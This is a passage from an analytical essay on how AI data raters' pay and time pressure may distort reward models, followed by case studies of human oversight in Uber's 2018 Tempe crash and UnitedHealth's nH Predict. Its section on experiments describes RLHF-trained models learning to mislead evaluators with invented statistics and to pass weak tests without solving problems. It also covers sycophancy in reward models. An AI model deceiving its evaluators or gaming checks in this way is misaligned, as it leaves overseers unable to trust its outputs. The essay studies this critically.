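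### From the AI company to the rater

AI companies usually buy this work from contractors. Some contractors employ staff in offices, while others run websites where freelancers pick up tasks one at a time. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, which Silva published in March 2026 for SOMO, a Dutch research centre, identifies at least 30 contractors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva relied on public sources because the companies rarely name their contractors, so the true numbers are probably higher. The contractors also supply people who label images or moderate posts, so only some of their workers rate a chatbot's answers.

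Contracting companies often depend on one or two clients. Silva found that a single client could provide 14 to 48 per cent of a contractor's revenue, while the client could choose among several contractors. In 2023, Appen's US workers on the model now called Gemini won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. The next year Google, which provided about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue, ended its contract with the company. Google said it wanted efficiency, and the timing alone doesn't show that the pay rise led to the decision. Other contractors could still conclude that it did when their own workers ask for more.

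Contracts can also end for reasons that have nothing to do with the work. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, another large contractor. Google, which reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue, stopped working with the company. A month later Scale announced that it was cutting 200 employees and 500 contract workers. Scale told Silva that Meta's investment had no connection to workers' earnings or opportunities.

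*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, has the best recent figures on American workers. AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and TechEquity campaigns on technology and work. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear.

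Some of the answers bear more directly on the quality of the ratings.

| Answer | Share of workers |
|---|---|
| The measures used to judge my work are completely clear | 14% |
| My training was highly effective | 15% |
| I get tasks I'm not trained for at least once a month | 83% |
| I have to meet an estimated time for each task | 69% |

More than half of the workers with time targets said the targets often allowed too little time to do the task accurately. More than 60 per cent had skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason. Skipping keeps a careless rating out of the data, but long and difficult tasks may then go to workers who are willing to rush them.

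The survey probably over-represents workers with grievances, because AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited people through social media and worker networks. Their summary also says 87 per cent of workers "regularly" got tasks they weren't trained for, but that figure appears to count everyone who did not answer "never". The interviews are more useful for showing how pressure passes down the contracting chain to workers. One worker on Google projects remembered a meeting, held before the contractor had won the project, at which the man in charge said, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

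### Sama in Nairobi

Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi, labelled text for OpenAI. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that Sama's Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling passages that described sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

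OpenAI used these workers' labels to train a filter that would recognise toxic text and keep it from ChatGPT's users. The workers were not choosing between a chatbot's answers. TIME documented how the work affected the people who read the passages, but did not report that the labels were poor or that the filter worked badly because of them. The case therefore belongs with what Raji and Dobbe call harms of production.

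Sama later supplied workers for Meta's AI systems, including its Ray-Ban smart glasses. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed one of these workers, identified as Grace. She worked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. for 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230. If she worked 22 shifts a month, she earned about $1.30 an hour. She said Meta's own software tracked her output and bathroom breaks.

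In February 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the glasses captured intimate recordings and that Meta disclosed little about how it stored or used them. Grace said Meta emptied the workers' task queues that night and managers began looking for people who might have talked to reporters. On 16 April Sama announced that Meta was ending its work in Nairobi and that more than 1,000 people would lose their jobs. Grace said workers were told the article was the reason. Neither company answered Arends's questions, and much of this account rests on one anonymous worker.

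If Grace is right, the damage went beyond lost wages. Workers who handle a product's data may be the first to notice that it records things it shouldn't. When they can lose their jobs over a leak, they have good reason to keep quiet, which leaves the company and the public with less oversight.

### Experts for hire

A rater with no legal training can't properly judge a contract drafted by a chatbot, so AI companies also hire lawyers, programmers, bankers and scientists through brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier. The Turkish news site bianet reports that Mercor's annualised revenue reached roughly $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Mercor says it accepts only 1 or 2 per cent of applicants.

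More qualified raters also worked under tight time limits. A communications specialist who spoke to bianet under the pseudonym Victoria graded answers for a leading AI company. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she lost her pay for any task that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks, and she spent the rest of the time refreshing her screen. When workers on the project asked about faulty tasks or changed guidelines, team leaders rarely replied.

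Companies also don't always use the expertise they recruit. A biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that most of her project's tasks were the same for people with and without advanced degrees. A worker at Outlier, hired for their business knowledge, said a reviewer with no background in the subject had marked down their answer. Managers advised the worker to raise their average score by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

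### How working conditions can enter a reward model

Raters can notice a confident tone at once, but checking a fact takes time, and the way they are paid can discourage them from doing it. Suppose a contractor pays $1.25 for a comparison and allows five minutes. A rater who keeps to the limit earns $15 an hour. If she spends ten minutes on each comparison because she looks up doubtful claims, she earns $7.50 an hour. Like the cutters in Durham who were paid by the yard, she earns more if she skips the difficult part. A worker at the contractor Telus said he might have to check a three-hour video for rule violations but could claim only five minutes' pay.

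Pay can also bias what workers report. One worker at Outlier had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. Someone paid this way has a reason to report a trivial slip as a failure, and a model trained on such reports could learn to be too cautious.

A rater working outside her field can judge little except style, even with plenty of time. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it changed this policy in late 2024 and encouraged raters to rate the parts they understood. Under the new policy, a rater could approve a medical answer because its introduction was clear, even if the dose in the second paragraph was wrong.

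Good instructions could limit the damage, but raters need someone to tell when they find a fault in them. Silva cites press reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters for Gemini, had dismissed workers who raised concerns about pay and conditions. The reports don't describe anyone losing a job for questioning a rating guideline, but workers who have seen colleagues dismissed may hesitate to point out that a guideline makes no sense.

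Tired raters may be less attentive near the end of a shift. A narrow pool of raters causes a different problem, which rest and better pay won't fix. If most raters share a background, the reward model learns what people like them prefer, and a chatbot can please its raters while irritating users elsewhere.

#### What haste does to the scores

The formula behind the reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, shows how much any of this could matter. Turned around, it gives the gap between two answers' scores from p, the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B:

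r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose that when two answers differ only in correctness, 80 per cent of careful raters choose the correct one. Being correct is then worth ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39 points. Suppose also that when two answers differ only in style, 70 per cent of raters choose the more confident one. A confident style is then worth 0.85 points. If the two effects add up, a correct but hesitant answer beats a wrong but confident one by 0.54 points.

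Now the contractor cuts the time limit, so raters can no longer look anything up. Only 55 per cent choose the correct answer, which reduces the value of correctness to 0.20. Raters still notice a confident tone, so style is still worth 0.85, and the confident wrong answer scores 0.65 higher than the correct one.

Training then exaggerates the difference. The last column of the table shows how often the trained chatbot would give the correct, hesitant answer instead of the wrong, confident one. The calculation assumes that the starting model gave both answers equally often and that engineers set β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model, at 0.1.

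| Raters who choose the correct answer | Value of being correct | Lead over the confident wrong answer | Chatbot gives the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.54 | 99.5% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 | 93% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0 | 50% |
| 65% | 0.62 | −0.23 | 9% |
| 55% | 0.20 | −0.65 | 0.2% |

The chatbot goes from almost always right to almost always wrong, even though most raters in every row still prefer the correct answer when the two answers are otherwise alike. A company that tested raters only on such pairs would see a majority for the correct answer and might not worry.

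The result depends on the assumption that haste harms raters' fact-checking more than it harms their taste for confident style. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. If raters flipped coins on five comparisons out of six, the preference for correct answers would also fall from 80 to 55 per cent, but the preference for confident style would fall from 70 to 53 per cent and would be worth only 0.13. The correct answer would stay ahead, because pure carelessness weakens both preferences without changing their order. It seems likely that haste does more harm to fact-checking, but the formula can't confirm it.

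More data would help with random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons. But if a short time limit affects all raters in the same way, a million more comparisons will only measure the 55 per cent more precisely. Checking whether raters agree with each other would not necessarily reveal the problem either. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that low agreement can point to vague instructions, too little training or a subjective task, but raters who all fall for the same confident tone will agree closely.

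A company can catch some of this by slipping in questions it already knows the answers to. This works for dates and sums, but less well when people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better, and the company often wanted human raters for these cases.

### What experiments have found

The best-known experiment on rushed judgement is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Then they asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer, and the students had ten.

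Wen and colleagues trained the story model in two ways. One version used a reward model that imitated people who had judged earlier answers to such questions. The other used a reward model that learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
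|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, earlier judgements | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. The story model learned to back wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests a person was likely to try.

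The evaluators were paid well enough that low pay does not explain why they were fooled. A reader earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, or between $30 and $60 an hour without breaks. The time limit is a better candidate, since the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. But Wen and colleagues never varied the limit, so they can't say how many mistakes it caused. None of the rewards came from rushed paid raters, either. The people behind the first reward model had no time limit, Chatbot Arena's visitors were volunteers, and a computer ran the programming tests.

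The experiment also had more basic problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined its code after noticing that their own copy of the trained story model almost always answered with the same letter. They found that the software had cut the stories short. By their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could score an argument only by how convincing it sounded.

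Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model that could process them, and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or test the other reward model for stories, and they only briefly examined the programming task. They accept that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead, which Carroll had helped to show with simulated users in 2024. But they doubt whether ordinary training on paid raters' judgements does so as much as Wen and colleagues reported.

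Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't read everything either. The paper doesn't mention this choice, but the comparison is fair. A reward model that has never seen the story is in much the same position as a rater with no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues also ran their newer setup with the stories withheld again. The model learned to do little better than guess, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. This suggests that a model won't learn the facts when the judge can't check them. Whether it also learns to deceive seems to depend on other details of the training.

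Working conditions have a clearer effect on the labels themselves. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen divided 307 workers into six groups and varied their instructions and pay for labelling images. Workers given clear rules were 14 per cent more accurate than those given vague standards. A bonus also helped, and the group with both clear rules and a bonus was the most accurate, at 87.5 per cent. Clear rules improved accuracy at lower cost than the bonus did. Because the researchers deliberately varied instructions and pay, this is good evidence that both affect labels. But the images had right answers, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the results.

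*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups who wrote test conversations for IBM over about a year. The conversations were for chatbots that answer from documents. Seven people worked inside the company, earned an hourly wage and could talk to the researchers directly. Another 40 worked through an outside service, earned money for each task and heard from the researchers only through a go-between. The in-house group spent more time on the task and wrote better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones.

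The study supports the suspicion that distance from the client harms quality, but it can't separate the effect of distance from that of pay, because the inside group differed in both and perhaps also in experience. The loss of variety matters too, because a company that replaced a large outside workforce with a few well-informed employees could end up with too narrow a range of tastes.

Contractors could keep paying for each task and still reward care. Liu and colleagues study this mathematically, using the same principal-agent model that LaCroix applies to AI. They compare an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality, and calculate how far each falls short of the ideal, in which the company sees exactly how carefully someone works. The shortfall shrinks as the company checks more comparisons. By their formulas, going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts it about a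 hundredfold under steadily rising pay but only about fourteenfold under the bonus. Rejecting a whole task for running over time is closer to the all-or-nothing bonus, and it measures speed instead of care.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people who work for long periods under stress may come to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate and intense emotional support. If many raters on a project are under the same stress, averaging their ratings would not remove the shift, and the reward model would learn it. The chatbot might then comfort users in a way that appeals to people under stress.

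Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk claim only that this is plausible and can be tested. They offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate or label harmful content, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Some workers may move between the two jobs and carry the strain with them, but companies seldom release the records that would show it. Users' own preferences are a simpler cause that could also make a chatbot overly comforting. In April 2025, OpenAI's users rewarded warmth and flattery, though no contractor was putting them under pressure.

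### Harm to workers and harm to models

There is much stronger evidence that raters and other data workers are harmed than that their conditions make models worse. In the US survey, 62 per cent said their employer offered no mental health support, although many of them dealt with violent or abusive material. Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and psychological harm, according to bianet. A company would still owe workers for the hours they spent waiting even if it could prove that its models were unaffected.

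Badly treated workers don't always do bad work. Some stay careful even when they suffer for it. One of the surveyed workers, a former victims' advocate, volunteered for disturbing tasks because "someone has to train the bot". Good treatment doesn't guarantee good work either, as Wen's well-paid readers showed.

A few accounts trace how a working condition affected the data. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They earned about 10 US cents a post and had to check 40 an hour, which left them 90 seconds to judge a claim about politics or a flood. The time limit led some of them to let ChatGPT decide. But these workers were checking content, not rating model answers, and Dias did not trace how their labels affected a model's behaviour.

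No published experiment has traced the effect of raters' working conditions through to a chatbot's behaviour. Researchers could give the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, one with three minutes and the other with 15, then train a reward model and a chatbot on each group's choices. If both chatbots were equally accurate, haste would not explain their errors. AI companies could make a rougher comparison without hiring anyone, because preference data often comes with timestamps. They could check whether raters choose confident but wrong answers more often when they work quickly or are late in a shift. Until someone publishes such a study, the claim that raters' conditions have misaligned a particular chatbot remains a reasonable inference from studies of the separate steps.

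### Machines in place of raters

All of this may matter less if companies replace human raters with software, which doesn't get tired or lose pay for working slowly. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers against written principles and choose the less harmful one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training its R1 model to reason by rewarding solutions to maths and programming problems that software could check.

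This objection is strong for problems with a checkable answer. If software can run a program and test whether it works, it hardly matters how rushed a human rater would have been. But an automated check can also be superficial. In Wen's programming task, the reward came from two simple tests, and the model learned to pass simple tests without solving the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. Someone has to write those tests, and a company that pays people by the piece to do it may get only a couple of simple ones.

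Most conversations have no such test. Software can't determine whether a reply to a grieving user was kind, or whether an explanation of a tax rule was clear enough. Anthropic still used human comparisons for helpfulness, and for general questions DeepSeek used reward models trained on human preferences. A model that judges answers can also reproduce the preferences of the people whose choices trained it, including the preference for sycophantic answers that Sharma and colleagues sometimes found in reward models. Replacing raters with such a model would remove the time limit but keep the preferences that raters formed under it.

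Demand for human work has not collapsed so far. Mercor's growth suggests that companies are spending more on specialists, though revenue doesn't show how much of the money pays for comparing answers. Silva reports that data workers increasingly test chatbots after release. Fewer people may compare answers in future, while more may write difficult questions, marking schemes and the principles that an AI judge applies. A mistake in a marking scheme affects every answer the judge scores with it, rather than a single pair, so rushing the person who writes it could do more harm than rushing a rater.

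## A test driver and insurance reviewers as overseers

Raters judge a model's answers so that engineers can train it. Other people supervise automated systems at work, and companies often name them as the ones in charge. These overseers need time and attention to catch the system's mistakes, and the authority to correct them. They also need protection from punishment, because people who risk their jobs by overruling a machine will soon stop doing it.

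Someone can lack any of these and still be called an overseer. Uber employed a test driver to watch over an experimental self-driving car, which killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, says its doctors decide how long it will pay for patients' care after they leave hospital, though its staff also consult a program that predicts how long patients will need that care.

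### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

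| Seconds before impact | Software | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to bicycle, soon predicted to continue along the next lane | Looking down |
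| 1.5 | Changes the label to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes the label to bicycle, now in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed the label, it treated the pedestrian as a new object and discarded the record of where she had been, which was the evidence that she was walking across the road. It modelled unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them. But the software was not designed to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

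Uber had also restricted emergency braking. If only very hard braking could prevent a crash, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm and gave the driver a chance to take over, but it did not alert her during that second. If its hardest permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash, it sounded an alert and slowed gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

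A rough calculation shows how much these limits mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 19.3 metres per second, or 43 mph. Police tests showed that on this road it could lose about 9 metres per second of speed every second. If the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, the car would have had 18.4 metres left in which to slow down, so

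(impact speed)² = 19.3² − 2 × 9.0 × 18.4

This gives an impact speed of about 14 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph. Removing the one-second wait would not have been enough, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

Uber relied on the driver to intervene at such moments. A television show was streaming on her account for the whole trip, and she was looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no such activity. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to react in time to prevent the crash.

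### From two test drivers to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. Uber then simplified the recording with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that the change let it increase the number of test cars.

The driver now occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet. She also no longer had a colleague who could watch the road with her and might have objected to the phone. The NTSB concluded that removing the second person made the driver's job more demanding and took away a safeguard.

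Each car had a camera pointed at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash, who had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

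Her distraction also fits a pattern that researchers call automation complacency, in which people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop watching it closely. The less often the machine fails, the worse they become at noticing when it does. The software had already driven her around the same route 73 times. Complacency does not fully explain her distraction, however, because she deliberately turned on a television show.

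### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Uber crash as the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. Raji and Dobbe, who argue that accidents with AI systems often have social causes, write that the NTSB declared the official cause to be Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The NTSB did use that phrase, but not for the probable cause.

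The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

The NTSB does not assign blame, so this does not make the driver more to blame than the company. The driver could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, as could Uber by keeping a second person in the car or using the camera to check on her. Raji and Dobbe are wrong about the official cause, but they have a point about where the NTSB thought change was most needed. All six of its recommendations went to organisations: two each to the federal road safety agency and the state of Arizona, and one each to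 Uber and an association of motor vehicle administrators.

### Predicting how long a patient will need care

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private versions of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a program for patients who leave hospital but still need a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The program compares a new patient with about six million others in its database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

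Such an estimate could help a family plan, but it is only a proxy for what a particular patient needs, because two people with the same injury can recover at very different speeds. An estimate that is right for the typical patient will be too short for roughly half of all patients.

The main evidence that nH Predict influenced more than planning is a 2023 report by STAT, a health news site, based on internal documents. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT claimed that managers set clinical staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

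For a patient with a prediction of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Managers may instead have applied the target to an average, which would let a reviewer with 50 such patients allow ten extra days in total. A single patient who needed two more weeks would exceed that total unless the reviewer ended another patient's care early. A target like this would put pressure on reviewers to decide individual patients' care using a prediction about groups.

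If the company also added the resulting stays to its database, later predictions would partly reflect its own past refusals, just as police records can reflect where a force sent its patrols. There is no public evidence that it did so.

UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make coverage decisions and that they follow Medicare's criteria (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). A spokesperson for its sister company Optum said the program is "used as a guide" for providers and families (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Both statements could be true even if staff had the reported target, because a doctor might sign every refusal after those staff had prepared the case.

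### What the appeal figures show

In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about nine in ten appeals against denials succeeded but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed.

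Out of 10,000 denials, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 wins. Nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980 denials. Judging from the appeals alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all of those 9,980 were right, to 99.98 per cent, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 per cent too high for denials in general. But a frail patient with an equally strong case may be too ill to appeal.

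Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) also reports the patients' claim that the company approves any appeal that reaches a late stage, to keep patients from completing the process they are supposed to finish before suing. If that is true, it weakens the patients' own figure, because some wins reflect legal tactics and reveal little about whether the original denial was wrong.

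HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of these refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. These figures are better evidence that insurers refuse a lot of care they later accept they should cover, because they rest on hundreds of thousands of appeals. But they include all insurers and many kinds of treatment.

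Federal investigators came closer to a comparison by looking at appeals over nursing home stays. Insurers reversed about 95 per cent of appealed denials overall and 97 per cent of those that naviHealth had processed. This small difference is weak evidence that naviHealth's decisions were worse than others. To measure the error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed.

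### The lawsuit so far

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocks most of the patients' claims. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue because the court can decide them by reading the insurance documents. The outcome may therefore depend more on what UnitedHealth promised its customers than on how well nH Predict works.

The case could still reveal how the company used the program. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, the patients' requests for six of seven categories of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth then got an extra month, until 29 April, to hand them over because some records went back nearly nine years (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*).

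By August the two sides were arguing over whether the patients could recover part of their insurance premiums. UnitedHealth sought to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally prevents courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients objected in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that UnitedHealth could have raised this defence months earlier. The court had still not decided whether nH Predict drove the denials. Humana, which also used the program, faces a similar lawsuit.

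### Paying reviewers from the savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, required fewer than 400,000 prior authorisations in 2023, while Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million such decisions. In January 2026, traditional Medicare began using prior authorisation more widely in a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as nerve-stimulation implants and knee surgery for osteoarthritis, but only a qualified clinician may refuse a request.

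Medicare pays these vendors a share of the money it saves when a treatment fails review and the patient does not receive it, and adjusts the payment for quality. If a vendor's share were 10 per cent before adjustment, preventing one unnecessary $20,000 implant would earn it $2,000, while approving a necessary one would earn it nothing. The quality adjustment may reduce the incentive to refuse necessary treatment, depending on how well it detects wrongful refusals and how much money vendors can lose for them.

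UnitedHealth's reported target would have rewarded staff for agreeing with a prediction, even when the prediction favoured a longer stay. WISeR's payments reward the vendor for refusals, whatever its software recommends. The clinician who signs a refusal may not receive a bonus for it, but still works for a company that earns money from refusals. The payment rule is evidence of an incentive to refuse, but not evidence that any refusals were wrongful. Appeals alone would again be a poor way to find wrongful refusals.

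### An experiment on correcting AI suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when they can overrule an AI system without any risk. They recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Next to each table was a figure said to come from an AI system, and participants had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves to control the errors.

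Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply the figure rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. The abstract stresses this result, but overall accuracy did not fall: it was 68 per cent with the extra work and 66 per cent without it, and a statistical model that adjusted for other differences showed no effect. The extra work also made people less likely to reject correct suggestions, which offset the errors they missed.

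Even when accuracy stays the same, who is harmed by mistakes can change. In health insurance, a reviewer who accepts a wrongful denial harms the patient, while one who overturns a justified denial costs the insurer money. If reviewers must write a justification only when they depart from the program's prediction, they may make no more mistakes overall, but more of those mistakes could harm patients who needed longer care.

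Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 fee if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. A bonus had helped workers label images in the experiment by Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen. Beck and colleagues suggest that their own bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or that people were already doing their best. Because the bonus rewarded accuracy, the result doesn't show what happens when staff face discipline for departing from an algorithm.

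Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, so a company that chooses enthusiasts to supervise its system may get weaker supervision. However, fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about their attitudes, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

People's knowledge also affected which errors they caught. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Time, authority and protection would not have been enough to catch the second kind of error, because the overseer also has to understand the subject.

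The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed. Its participants were casual workers doing a short task, not doctors or drivers.

### What the overseers lacked

The driver in Tempe had the authority to take over by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a button, and nothing suggests that Uber punished drivers for doing so. But she wasn't paying attention, partly by choice and partly because Uber gave her a job that people do badly and seldom checked whether she was doing it. Uber allowed up to four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break. After the crash, it cut the limit to two hours, brought back the second person and installed a camera that sounds a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds.

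Protection from punishment mattered less to the test driver's ability to brake, but it may have affected what Uber learned. The company encouraged drivers to report their own and their colleagues' violations, yet it could dismiss them for using a phone at the wheel, so a driver who struggled to stay attentive had good reason not to report it. After the crash, Uber gave every employee a way to request a halt to testing over a safety concern.

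If STAT's report is right, UnitedHealth's staff mainly lacked protection from punishment. They could depart from the prediction, but they could be disciplined for doing so too often. That risk would also weaken their authority in practice, even if the medical directors formally kept theirs. The patients' own doctors often knew them best but had no authority over what the insurer would pay for.

There is no public evidence about how much time UnitedHealth's reviewers had for each case. A lawsuit against another insurer, Cigna, alleges that the company's software let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is accurate, those doctors had no time to use the authority they had.

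A human overseer can also be useful to a company without being much of a safeguard. Because Uber had a driver in every car, it did not have to send Arizona the safety statement required for testing empty cars. UnitedHealth can answer allegations about its program by pointing to its medical directors. In both cases, the person's presence is weak evidence of safety unless someone also checks what that person can do.

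### Would better software have prevented the harm?

Better automatic braking would probably have prevented the collision in Tempe. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber had also designed its software to switch off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with that system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down a great deal.

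A purely technical account therefore explains the crash itself well. Even Uber's reasons for disabling the Volvo system were technical, since the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Engineers solved both problems after the crash. But the technical account doesn't explain why Uber tested at 45 mph before solving them, with one driver and few checks. At the time, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite lacking safety experience.

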